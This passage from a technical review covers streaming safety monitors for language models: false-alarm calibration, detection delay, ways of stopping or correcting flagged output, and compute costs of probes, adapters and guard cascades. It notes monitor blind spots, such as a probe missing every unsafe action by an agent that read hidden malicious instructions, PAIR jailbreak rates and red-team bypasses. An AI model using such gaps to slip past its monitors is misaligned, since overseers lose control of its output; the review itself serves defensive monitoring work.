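If the monitor wrongly flags one token in 10,000 (p = 0.01%), a 500-token response has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. To bring that down to 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only one token in about 50,000.

Requiring a second high score reduces false alarms, but how much depends on the rule. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires the two high scores to be consecutive, whereas Li and colleagues count harmful tokens anywhere in the response and stop at the k-th. A larger k gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The table shows the chance of a false alarm under each rule, again assuming independent errors and p = 0.01%.

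| Length of a safe response | Any one token | Any two tokens | Two consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.0% | 0.005% | 0.0001% |
| 500 tokens | 4.9% | 0.12% | 0.0005% |
| 2,000 tokens | 18.1% | 1.8% | 0.002% |
| 8,000 tokens | 55.1% | 19.1% | 0.008% |

Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If a passage causes an error at one token, it will probably cause one at the next. This dependence makes the first column too pessimistic and the last far too optimistic. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that under any kind of dependence the chance of a false alarm is at least p and at most n × p. For 500 tokens, that range is 0.01% to 5%, so a token-level error rate is a poor guide to how often users will be interrupted.

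An operator should therefore measure false alarms on whole responses of realistic length, or on a larger unit. Gao argues for using whatever unit a person has to review. If an AI agent attempts a task ten times and each safe attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of safe tasks will produce at least one.

Another remedy is to require evidence from a longer stretch of text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) attributes many false alarms to single striking words in harmless conversations. Its method combines the several windows of text that most strongly support an alarm, which improved recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming monitors. This probably delays the alarm, because the evidence has to build up over several windows.

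### Setting the threshold

To calibrate a threshold, an operator runs the monitor on a set of safe responses, records the highest score in each, and picks a threshold that only a permitted share of the responses reach. Zibakhsh and colleagues used 1,703 safe responses. If the permitted share is 1%, 17 of them can raise an alarm. Because 17 is a small number, the actual false-alarm rate at that threshold could be from about 0.6% to 1.6%, even on responses of the same kind.

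Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use methods called risk control to allow for this uncertainty. They keep the simple rule of one threshold for all tokens and change only how to choose it. One method, conformal risk control, picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe calibration responses, k is how many of them would raise an alarm, and ε is the budget. The added 1 treats the next, unseen response as if it were a false alarm. With 1,703 responses and a 1% budget, k can be at most 16. The method guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays within the budget on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A particular set can still give a threshold that exceeds it.

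The other method guarantees more strongly, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the threshold from this particular calibration set keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget. It calculates an upper confidence limit for that rate and requires the limit to be within the budget. In Gao's version, this would allow only 10 false alarms among the 1,703 responses. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of this size would contain 10 or fewer false alarms slightly less than 5% of the time.

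Gao calculates that this method needs at least 59 independent safe examples for a 5% budget at 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 1% budget needs 299. With exactly 59 examples, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, even if few unsafe responses exceed it.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on step-by-step mathematics solutions and on harmful conversations, using scores from other models. The false alarm rate stayed within the guaranteed limits. A more complex method, which trains a separate estimator for every step, caught more wrong solutions but raised its alarms later. The simple thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average.

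The guarantees cover only false alarms, and detection depends on how good the monitor's scores are. The calibrated thresholds caught nearly all harmful responses on FineHarm, using a monitor trained on its token labels. They caught fewer than 80% with Llama Guard's scores on conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into causing harm. An operator can use the same methods to limit missed detections instead, but false alarms are then not limited.

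A high AUC does not prevent this. Gao tested a probe on an AI agent that had read hidden malicious instructions, with ten attempts at each task. The probe ranked individual attempts well, with an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent did something unsafe. AUC reflects the whole ranking, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few safe examples with the highest scores.

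Both methods also assume that the calibration data and the live traffic come from the same distribution. New users, a new version of the base model or an attacker who adapts to the monitor would break that assumption, and a later section describes how far thresholds can drift. Even when the assumption holds, the false-alarm budget limits only the average rate over all safe responses, so long answers or answers on sensitive subjects can have a much higher rate if the rate on other answers is low enough.

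### Detection while the response is unfolding

The main streaming test for ToRA uses 813 unsafe responses from the Qwen team's public test set. Human annotators marked the first sentence in which each response became unsafe or controversial. The team chose to label sentences because annotators seldom agree on the exact token, and it removed responses with inconsistent annotations.

Zibakhsh and colleagues replayed these responses one token at a time and set the thresholds on the 1,703 safe ones. An exact hit means the first alarm fell within the marked unsafe passage. The delay is the median number of tokens from the onset to the alarm. ToRA's figures are averages over three training runs.

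| | Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5% false-alarm budget** | | | |
| Detected | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Exact hits | 77.1% | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| Delay in tokens | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| **1% false-alarm budget** | | | |
| Detected | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Exact hits | 43.3% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| Delay in tokens | 17 | 12 | 8.3 |

ToRA and the guard detect about the same share, since a gap of one or two points is within the sampling error for 813 responses. Both detect clearly more than the probe. But the probe's disadvantage may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because at the 5% setting it flagged only 4.8% of a separate set of safe responses, compared with 8.3% for ToRA and 8.6% for the guard.

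ToRA's alarms come a little sooner than the guard's, which may be partly due to the guard's two-token rule. ToRA's scores also rise sharply when the unsafe passage begins. The median of the highest score in each response was 0.002 before that point and 0.984 after it.

Tightening the false-alarm budget from 5% to 1% makes all three monitors perform much worse. ToRA then misses about 40% of the unsafe responses, and its alarms come later because the score has to reach a higher threshold.

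The ranking reverses on SingStreamBench, the Sing Team's set of 210 manually checked responses. The set includes refusals of harmful requests and long harmless openings, which make it harder for a monitor to score well by reacting to the prompt. The AUC for whole responses was 0.986 for SingProbe, 0.945 for the guard and 0.928 for ToRA. The model that marked the onsets in SingStreamBench also annotated SingProbe's training data, and ToRA learned its onsets from a guard built by the team behind the 813 responses. Each test may therefore favour monitors whose training labels came from the same source as the test.

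## Stopping, correcting or redirecting the output

How many false alarms users can tolerate depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it cuts the answer short, the user loses the rest, so false alarms have to be rare. If it rewrites or resamples the flagged text, a false alarm may waste only some computing time.

### Stopping the answer

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop generating, as Zibakhsh and colleagues suggest for ToRA. An unflagged answer is then exactly what the base model would have written. A false alarm cuts off a harmless answer, which happens to one safe response in 20 at a 5% false-alarm rate.

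Even a correct alarm comes slightly late, so a few unsafe tokens may already be on the screen. A service could prevent this by holding back the newest tokens. At ToRA's speed, a buffer of 20 tokens would delay the text by only about 60 milliseconds.

Obeso and colleagues tested whether their hallucination adapters could be used to stop wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They used adapters trained with the KL loss at λ = 0.5. When any token's score exceeded the threshold, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with an admission such as "I don't know". The table gives their results at a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

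| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% | 87% |

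Out of 100 questions, Llama 3.3 70B alone gets about 21 right and 55 wrong, and declines the rest. With the monitor, it gets about 10 right and 9 wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider losing about half the correct answers too much for practical use.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer has value 1 and a wrong one does harm c. Stopping is better than not stopping if 45c is greater than 12, so c must be above about 0.27. But if c is above 1, declining every question would be better, because half of the remaining answers are wrong. The monitor therefore helps at this threshold only when c is between about 0.27 and 1. An operator for whom wrong answers do more harm would need a stricter threshold and would get even fewer answers.

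Losing 55% of the right answers is far worse than the 70B model's result on TriviaQA, where the detector caught more of the wrong answers at a false positive rate of only 10%. But TriviaQA was an easier test because it left out borderline questions and scored only the answer itself, whereas on SimpleQA any token in the response could trigger the detector. The models also get most SimpleQA questions wrong, so some of their right answers are probably lucky guesses, which a good uncertainty detector would flag too.

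Accuracy on attempted questions can't be the only measure, since a system that answered one easy question correctly and declined the rest would score 100%. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) reviews 116 works and argues for measuring factual correctness, faithfulness to a source, informativeness and answer coverage separately.

Unlike with ToRA, even an unflagged answer can differ from the original model's, because these adapters stay on throughout.

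### Asking the model to reconsider

An alarm can also prompt the model to check its own claim. In Prasad and colleagues' system, a probe flags a suspicious entity, and the model then maintains, retracts or corrects the claim in a separate context. The software can insert the correction into the answer before the model continues. A false alarm leaves the answer unchanged if the model maintains the claim, but the model may instead retract something true.

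Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B by reinforcement learning to handle these alarms. Two further probes graded its retractions and corrections, at about one ninetieth of the cost of a large model with web search. Using the best of 32 sampled corrections for each alarm, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 13 came from resolving the flagged errors and 10 from the retrained model hallucinating less. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text as it was generated, which reduced hallucinations in what followed, a benefit that checking only the finished answer would not provide.

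Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it also changes text that the monitor doesn't flag. But even without this training, the original model's hallucinations fell by roughly 31% with the same monitor and inserted corrections.

### Switching on a safety adapter when needed

A system can also redirect an answer by changing the next-token probabilities. In *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023) did this at every token by multiplying a frozen model's probabilities by those of a small separate language model and rescaling the result. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the chance that GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from about 20% to 3%. However, a correction applied at every token also affects answers that didn't need correcting.

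Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, switch on a safety adapter only when an answer seems about to become unsafe. They work with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Their adapter changes what the model writes, and a linear probe on the final layer, called the recogniser, does the monitoring. Each decoding step has four parts:

1. The model processes the text so far, with the adapter on or off as the previous step determined. This produces the probabilities for the next token and a final hidden state.
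2. The recogniser converts that hidden state into a score between 0 and 1.
3. The software draws the next token from the probabilities it already has.
4. If the score is above 0.8, the software sets a counter to 8. Otherwise it lowers the counter by 1, stopping at 0. The adapter is on in the next step if the counter is above 0.

If the score crosses 0.8 at token 100, the adapter is on for tokens 101 to 108. Another crossing at token 105 extends this to token 113. The score comes too late to affect the token drawn in the same step, so the first risky token can still appear in the output.

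For Qwen3.5-9B, the recogniser has 8,194 weights and the rank-16 adapter, placed in the middle five layers, has 6.1 million. The training data came from SPA-VL, a public set of image questions with good and bad answers. Language models located the point where each bad answer became risky, discarded the text after it and wrote a new ending that began with a transition such as "I should stop here" and continued safely. The adapter learned to write only the new endings, and the recogniser learned to give a high score where they begin.

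The next table compares three versions of each model. The safety score averages five benchmarks, and the capability score averages three general tests of image understanding.

| Model | Safety: original | SafeRI | Always on | Capability: original | SafeRI | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.6 | 88.3 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 57.2 |
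| Qwen3.5-2B | 86.5 | 87.7 | 84.7 | 61.1 | 62.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 83.5 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 54.8 |

Gating the adapter, as SafeRI does, protects capability. SafeRI lowers capability scores by at most 1.5 points, compared with 5 to 16 points when the adapter is always on. The always-on adapter also makes the model refuse too often, which lowers the 9B model's XSTest score from 90.5 to 81.3, whereas SafeRI leaves that score unchanged.

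The safety gains are small, partly because the original models already refused most harmful requests. On HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in images, SafeRI cut the 9B model's unsafe responses from 5.1% to 1.7%. SafeRI did little against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly revises a harmful request. Within ten attempts, PAIR succeeded on 25.3% of requests against the original model and 24.1% against SafeRI.

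Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because Ma and colleagues chose the threshold using some of the same benchmarks they report results on. With a threshold of 0.8, the average over five benchmarks rose by 1.46 points, but at 0.7 it fell by 0.45. Window length also mattered, since extending it from 8 to 12 tokens returned the safety score to the original model's level.

The adapter changes the original model's answer only if the recogniser fires. A false alarm makes it interrupt a harmless answer, probably with a refusal. Generation returns to the original weights once the window closes, but it continues from the refusal, so the user may not get the rest of the answer. Between 3.9% and 8.0% of the activations that Ma and colleagues examined were false. Those activations came from benchmarks full of risky requests, so the share of activations that are false would probably be much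 higher on ordinary traffic.

Monitoring also slows the model down. On 20 harmful requests, SafeRI took 8.9 seconds per answer, compared with 7.5 for the original model, even though SafeRI generated about a quarter fewer tokens.

A simpler gate is set before the answer begins. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that reads the prompt once with the safety adapter off, computes a number g between 0 and 1, and multiplies the adapter's contribution by g for the whole answer. This can affect the first token, and a mild false alarm has only a mild effect. But the gate can't adjust if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer. Any g above 0 also changes the model's probabilities, whereas a closed SafeRI gate leaves them unchanged.

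### Rewriting the response with a specialised adapter

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, repair the response after the base model has finished it. They use seven activated LoRA adapters, which can all reuse the base model's KV cache. One is a router that classifies the response, and the other six correct profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence and general harm.

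After the base model finishes its response, the software appends the router's invocation sequence and the router picks the most likely class. If the router finds no harm, the system can return the original response. Otherwise, the software replaces the router's sequence with that of the corrector for that class, which writes a new version. An operator can add a corrector for another kind of harm without changing the base model or the other correctors, but has to retrain the router.

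The router's weighted F1 was above 80% on three safety datasets with either Granite 3.3 2B or 8B as the base model. Most models prompted to do the same task without training for it did worse, but Gemma 12B did about as well on two of the datasets. The labels came from one of IBM's guard models, so the F1 partly measures how closely the router imitates that model.

A judge model, Llama 70B, compared each correction with the original harmful response. The table shows how often it preferred the correction, averaged over the six harms, with Granite 3.3 2B as the base model.

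| Dataset | Untrained model, prompted to correct | Trained correctors without the router | Router and correctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 95% | 96% | 85% |
| SafeRLHF | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| HarmfulQA | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The untrained model did as well as the trained correctors, and better than the complete system. With a second judge, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the complete system still trailed the untrained model by 3 to 5 points on BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, but led by 2 on HarmfulQA. The correctors do well without the router, so routing mistakes probably cause most of the loss. An operator could skip the correctors, prompt the base model to fix flagged responses, and still reuse the cache.

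The test is also easy to pass, because a bland refusal could win most comparisons against a harmful response. Campbell and colleagues note that their evaluation may not measure whether the correction still answers the user's question.

The main argument for activated adapters here is speed. The researchers ran five-turn conversations on a gaming graphics card with 8 GB of memory, calling the router and a corrector at every turn. The wait for the first token grew with every turn with ordinary LoRA but stayed constant with activated LoRA.

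Cache reuse doesn't shorten the rewriting, so replacing a response with one of similar length roughly doubles the generation time. The system must also hold back the original until the router has classified it, so users can't read the response as the model writes it.

A false alarm sends a harmless response to a corrector meant for harmful ones. The corrector is prompted to return an empty string if it finds no harm, so the system can still keep the original. But the tests focused mainly on harmful responses, so they provide little evidence of how often the system would make a harmless one worse.

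The router can choose only one harm at a time. If a response contains both a slur and instructions for violence, the system calls a single corrector, which may leave the other problem in place. Running the router again on the corrected text might help, but would require another rewrite.

### Writing a passage again

Rewriting gives the corrector the faulty text to work from. A system can instead discard that text, let the original model try again, and use the monitor to choose the best attempt. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DiVR that does this.

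Diffusion language models start with a row of masked positions and fill in several at each step, not strictly from left to right. They predict every position with the whole response in view. Oh and colleagues use responses of 256 or 512 tokens, which the model fills in blocks of 32. Each block takes 16 steps, so the model fills in about two tokens per step. In ordinary decoding, the model never changes a token after filling it in.

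Oh and colleagues first tested whether masking the wrong tokens and predicting them again is enough to correct them. They used small Sudoku puzzles, where every cell has one correct digit. A probe on the hidden states detected wrong digits better than the model's own confidence did (AUC 0.838 against 0.685). But when the researchers masked every wrong cell and no others in 77 failed puzzles and let the model refill them, it solved only 6. The model usually repeated the mistake because the surrounding text still supported it. DiVR therefore discards a whole block at once.

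The verifier is an adapter monitor. It runs the frozen model with a rank-32 adapter, averages the final hidden states over all response positions, including the masked ones, and passes the result to a small neural network:

score = σ(MLP(average of the hidden states))

The verifier's score estimates whether the finished answer will be correct. For mathematics, the verifier was trained on four of the model's answers to each of 2,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every partial answer received the same label as its finished version. A second loss term trained the verifier to rank correct answers above wrong ones for the same question.

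When a block is complete, the software turns the adapter on and scores the text so far. If the score is below 0.5, the model writes four alternatives to the block, and the software keeps whichever of the five versions scores highest. It does this at most three times per problem.

One problem was to find the price of a handbag that cost $20 less than three times the price of an $80 pair of shoes. The model's first block gave 3 × 80 as 220, and the verifier scored it 0.019. Three of the alternatives also scored below 0.4, but one had the correct product, 240, and scored 0.990. The model continued from that block and reached the right answer, $220.

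The next table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and two programming benchmarks. Cost is the number of forward passes, including the verifier's, relative to ordinary decoding.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DiVR | Cost of DiVR | Best of four complete answers, chosen by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Base, fine-tuned | 35.3% | 43.4% | 1.9–3.5× | 44.9% |
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 39.4% | 44.8% | 1.6–2.6× | 49.8% |
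| Dream 7B Instruct | 45.0% | 54.8% | 1.7–2.9× | 59.0% |

Sampling four complete answers takes about four times as much computation as ordinary decoding and is more accurate for all three models. DiVR gets most of that gain on the fine-tuned model with less computation, but only about half of it on LLaDA Instruct. Two search methods that rely on the model's own confidence or judgement reached 39.1% and 37.3% accuracy on the fine-tuned model and used more computation than DiVR.

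The adapter accounts for much of the improvement. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned model scored 68.7% with ordinary decoding and 78.8% with DiVR. When Oh and colleagues trained only the small network, on unmodified hidden states, the score fell to 74.2% and compute rose from 2.1 to 3.1 times that of ordinary decoding. Asking the model whether its partial solution was right gave 67.9%, slightly worse than no checking.

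False alarms are common in DiVR but do little damage. After the first block, the verifier flagged 76% of the GSM8K solutions that would have ended up wrong and 22% of those that would have been right. A flag requires extra computation but changes the text only if an alternative scores higher. If no block scores below the threshold, the answer is the same as in ordinary decoding. Over the whole test, DiVR corrected 154 wrong answers and made 20 of about 900 right answers wrong.

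On GSM8K, 114 of the 154 repairs began in the first block. That block usually settles how the model interprets the problem, and later blocks build on any error in that interpretation. The best time to intervene may therefore be before the monitor is most accurate. On pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the verifier ranked 71% correctly after one block and 92% at the end.

Choosing the highest-scoring version risks favouring text that the verifier scores too highly. Oh and colleagues checked for this at 436 points in 150 GSM8K solutions, after calibrating the scores. The verifier overestimated the success rate by about two percentage points whether or not the system had chosen among five versions, so the selection added no visible bias. The bias could be much larger with hundreds of versions to choose from. It would also be harder to notice in a safety monitor, because harmful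 text has no answer key to check the scores against.

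## Cost and other trade-offs against guard models and probes

The most efficient monitor depends on which resource is scarce. On a laptop, this is usually memory, both the capacity to store weights and the bandwidth to read them. On a busy server, it may be compute or memory for caches.

### The cost of checking one answer

Suppose Llama 3 8B reads a 3,500-token prompt and writes a 500-token answer for one user on an H100. Generating the answer takes about 2.5 seconds, because the chip reads 16 GB of weights and about half a gigabyte of cache for every token. The table estimates what each monitor would add. For arithmetic, the estimates count only multiplications by the weights, and they assume the chip runs at its full rated speed.

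| Monitor | Stored weights | Own cache | Added arithmetic | Added memory traffic | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8 KB | none | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Adapter that stays on, merged into the model | 8 KB | none | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Adapter in the same decoding step, upper half of the layers | 14 MB | none | 6% | 0.1% | 2 ms |
| Activated adapter, one check at the end | 38 MB | 3 MB | 0.5% | 0.2% | 5 ms |
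| Ordinary adapter, second pass at the end | 27 MB | 524 MB | 100% | 0.2% | 65 ms |
| 0.6B guard, checking every token | 1.2 GB | 459 MB | 7% | 10% | 240 ms |
| 8B guard, checking every token | 16 GB | 524 MB | 100% | 100% | 2.5 s |

Merging the adapter into the model's weights adds no computation, but it changes the text the model writes. An ordinary adapter needs a second pass, which takes as much arithmetic as an 8B guard model reading the finished conversation once. Sharing weights therefore saves storage but not computation. An adapter that runs in the decoding step repeats almost half the arithmetic for each token of the answer, but it adds only 6% in total because it can skip every prompt token except the last.

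Real delays are longer than these because software adds overhead. ToRA, the monitor that shares the decoding step, adds about 0.1 milliseconds per token on Qwen3-0.6B, roughly ten times as long as reading its weights should take.

*AERIC* (2026) measures a more typical pairing, with Qwen3-8B as the base model. Its monitor, a probe with 387 trained weights, increased the time per answer by 2.3%. Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, which has half as many weights as the base model, increased it by 79%. Two guards not designed for streaming, ShieldGemma 9B and WildGuard 7B, increased it by 159% and 217%, although they ran only once every eight tokens. All these figures are for one user and answers of at most 64 tokens.

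### When many users share the chip

Running the adapter in the decoding step adds little time because decoding for one user leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Once that spare capacity is gone, the added time depends on how much arithmetic the adapter needs.

A token needs about two operations for every weight it passes through. Attention adds 4 × s × d operations per head, where s is the number of cached tokens and d the head length, as Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, derives. For Qwen3-0.6B with about 4,000 cached tokens:

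- one layer: 31 million operations for the weights and 34 million for attention, or 65 million
- the base model: 28 × 65 million, plus 311 million for the output head, or 2.13 billion
- the monitor: 14 × 65 million, minus the one attention block it shares and plus its adapters and head, or 0.87 billion

The monitor therefore adds 41%, which matches the figure Zibakhsh and colleagues calculated for ToRA. In a larger model, the output head is a smaller part of the total, so the added share is closer to half. For Llama 3 8B, it is 46% of the multiplications by weights.

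Extra arithmetic takes extra time only when arithmetic is the bottleneck. According to Singh, an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it has spare capacity for multiplying by the weights until it serves about 295 requests at once. With the monitor, that capacity runs out at about 200 requests (295 / 1.46).

Each request has its own cache, so the cache's share of memory traffic grows with the number of requests. For Llama 3 8B with long texts, *HiKV* (2026) puts that share at about 20% for one request and over 90% for 64. A monitor that shares the model's cache avoids adding to this traffic. Even a small guard model adds a lot. For example, a 0.6B guard built on Qwen3 needs nearly as much cache per token as Llama 3 8B.

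The next table combines these effects for Llama 3 8B on one H100. The time for a decoding step is the time to read the weights or the time to multiply by them, whichever is longer, plus the time to read the caches. The entries show how much each monitor would lengthen the step if the guard ran on the same chip and checked every token.

| Requests at once | Adapter, 100 tokens each | 0.6B guard, 100 tokens each | Adapter, 1,000 tokens each | 0.6B guard, 1,000 tokens each |
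|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| 64 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 35% |
| 256 | 22% | 21% | 9% | 62% |
| 400 | 37% | 23% | 13% | does not fit in memory |

The full 46% is a worst case that applies to very short texts in very large batches. With 1,000 tokens per request, reading the caches takes so long that the extra arithmetic adds at most about 13%. With 4,000 tokens per request, the H100's 80 GB of memory fills up at about 120 requests, before arithmetic becomes the limit. A small guard adds less overhead than the adapter only when there are many short conversations. The guard could also reduce cache traffic by checking in blocks of, say, 50 tokens, but its alarms would then come later.

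Nobody has measured a monitor like ToRA with more than one user. The closest measurements come from speculative decoding, which uses the same idle arithmetic to check guessed tokens:

- *Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that its speedup on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.73-fold to 1.21-fold as the batch grew from 1 to 128.
- In *AgentSpec* (2026), a method that made Qwen3-8B more than 2.5 times faster for one request made it slower once the maximum batch size exceeded 32.
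- *JS$^2$* (2026) reports a slowdown at high load even with a single guessed token per request. This is the nearest equivalent to a monitor's one extra row, although producing the guess also takes time.

These results suggest that real servers run out of spare arithmetic capacity well before the ideal limit of 200 to 300 requests. But *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gained more from speculative decoding at large batch sizes than at small ones, while the much larger Llama 4 Maverick gained less. An operator would therefore have to time the monitor on the actual service.

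### Speculative Probing

Many recent models include a small extra layer that drafts tokens for speculative decoding. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) uses the same layer as a monitor.

The drafting layer normally takes two vectors, the base model's final hidden state and the embedding of the token the model has just chosen. It joins them, shrinks the result to the usual length, passes it through one transformer layer with its own KV cache, and predicts the following token. To classify a text, Zhang and colleagues put a trained vector in place of the token's embedding. Such a vector is called a soft prompt, because it takes the place of a token but doesn't correspond to any word. A linear classifier then reads the output:

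a = draft(h, e), and then score = σ(w · a)

Here h is the final hidden state, e the soft prompt and w the classifier's weights. Training changes only e and w. The software can repeat the step with more soft prompts, each time using the previous output a in place of h.

This takes (k + 1) × d trained weights, where k is the number of soft prompts and d is the length of the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues give a figure of 16,000 to 20,000 weights per task. For a model with hidden states of length 4,096, the formula gives 8,192 weights with one soft prompt and 24,576 with five.

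The method falls between a probe and an adapter monitor. It changes no weights inside the model, but the soft prompt can collect information from the whole text through the drafting layer's attention. The software discards the soft prompt's key and value after each check, so drafting and writing continue as before.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with two probes. One is a small neural network that reads the last token's final hidden state. The other, MultiMax by Kramár and colleagues, scores every token in ten ways, takes the highest score from each way and adds up the ten results. The table gives accuracy in percent with Qwen3.5-27B as the base model. GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, was not trained for the tasks and worked from a written description.

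| Task | Last-token probe | MultiMax | One soft prompt | Five soft prompts | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user contradict the system prompt? | 81.7 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| Does the model's reasoning go in circles? | 88.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 51.5 |
| Does the reasoning explore several approaches? | 74.5 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 53.0 |
| Is the prompt unsafe? (many languages) | 75.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |

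Each test set has only 200 to 500 examples, so gaps of two or three points mean little. Speculative Probing and MultiMax are about equally accurate, and both are clearly better than the last-token probe on two of the four tasks. Using more soft prompts doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

On the safety task, two 8B guard models scored lower, Qwen3Guard at 74.5% and Llama Guard 3 at 67.3%. This gap reflects familiarity with the dataset's labels more than the drafting layer, because the probes had trained on 10,000 prompts from the same dataset, while the guards applied their own standards. Even the last-token probe scored slightly higher than both guards. The dataset's definition of harm is also unusual, since it labels the question of whether Joe Biden is an idiot as unsafe.

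A test on another dataset, WildGuardMix, is more encouraging, though it covers only one model and one dataset. Without retraining, Speculative Probing on Qwen3.5-9B scored 79.0%, about the same as on its own data, while MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0%. Speculative Probing also seems to depend on the quality of the drafting layer. Qwen's was trained together with the base model. MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose drafting layer came later, reached only 64% to 66% on the safety task, well below Qwen3Guard.

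Zhang and colleagues estimate that each additional classifier adds less than 1% overhead, but they did not measure latency. In a model with 32 layers, running one more layer for every token would add about 3% to the computation, so their estimate must assume less frequent checks. Their claim to use less compute than MultiMax holds only for a single verdict on a long text. A streaming MultiMax probe can keep its highest scores so far and needs about 400,000 multiplications for each new token, whereas one layer of an 8B model needs about 200 million.

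### How many layers a monitor needs

An adapter monitor would suit busy servers better if it needed fewer layers. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this on a large model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They added a copy of its last layer as a separate branch and retrained the copy to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. The other layers stayed frozen and served both branches. They used ordinary retraining rather than a low-rank adapter, but the path through the model resembles ToRA's.

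The single retrained layer detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier that needs a quarter of the large model's computation. The researchers put the layer's own computation at about 4%, an illustrative figure because the model's real dimensions are confidential. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

ToRA's 14 adapted layers may therefore be more than a large model needs. A path through one layer of Llama 3 8B would add about 3% to the arithmetic of decoding instead of 46%. But the Anthropic classifier used a paragraph of instructions, added after the prompt, to judge whether the dialogue was harmful. This let the frozen layers compute the relevant information before the retrained layer used it. A per-token monitor would need far too much computation to do the same, because the instructions would have to pass through the whole model at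 every token.

The study also covered only prompts, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose partly because input tokens make up most of what a service processes. A monitor that runs only on the answer therefore increases a service's total computation by a much smaller percentage than it increases the computation used for decoding.

### Cheap monitors first, expensive ones second

Most traffic is harmless, so an operator can run a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only on what looks suspicious. The average cost of such a cascade is

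cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two monitors and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. Suppose a probe costs 0.1% of the base model's computation, a guard costs 25%, and the probe passes on 5.5% of exchanges. The total is 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built by Anthropic, in which a linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a guard fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. In a month of shadow deployment on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard, and the system flagged 0.05%.

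A single guard that read both prompt and answer used 150% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of guards. A cascade of two guards used 28% as much, and the cascade with a probe used 3.5%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the original guards used computation equal to 23.7% of the base model's, and the new system about 1%. The two sources are consistent, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

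Testing showed no clear loss of safety. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious way around the new system. They would have found about four at the previous generation's rate and about two at the two-guard cascade's rate. These counts are too small to show that the new system is safer, but testers would probably have found more ways around it if it were much less safe.

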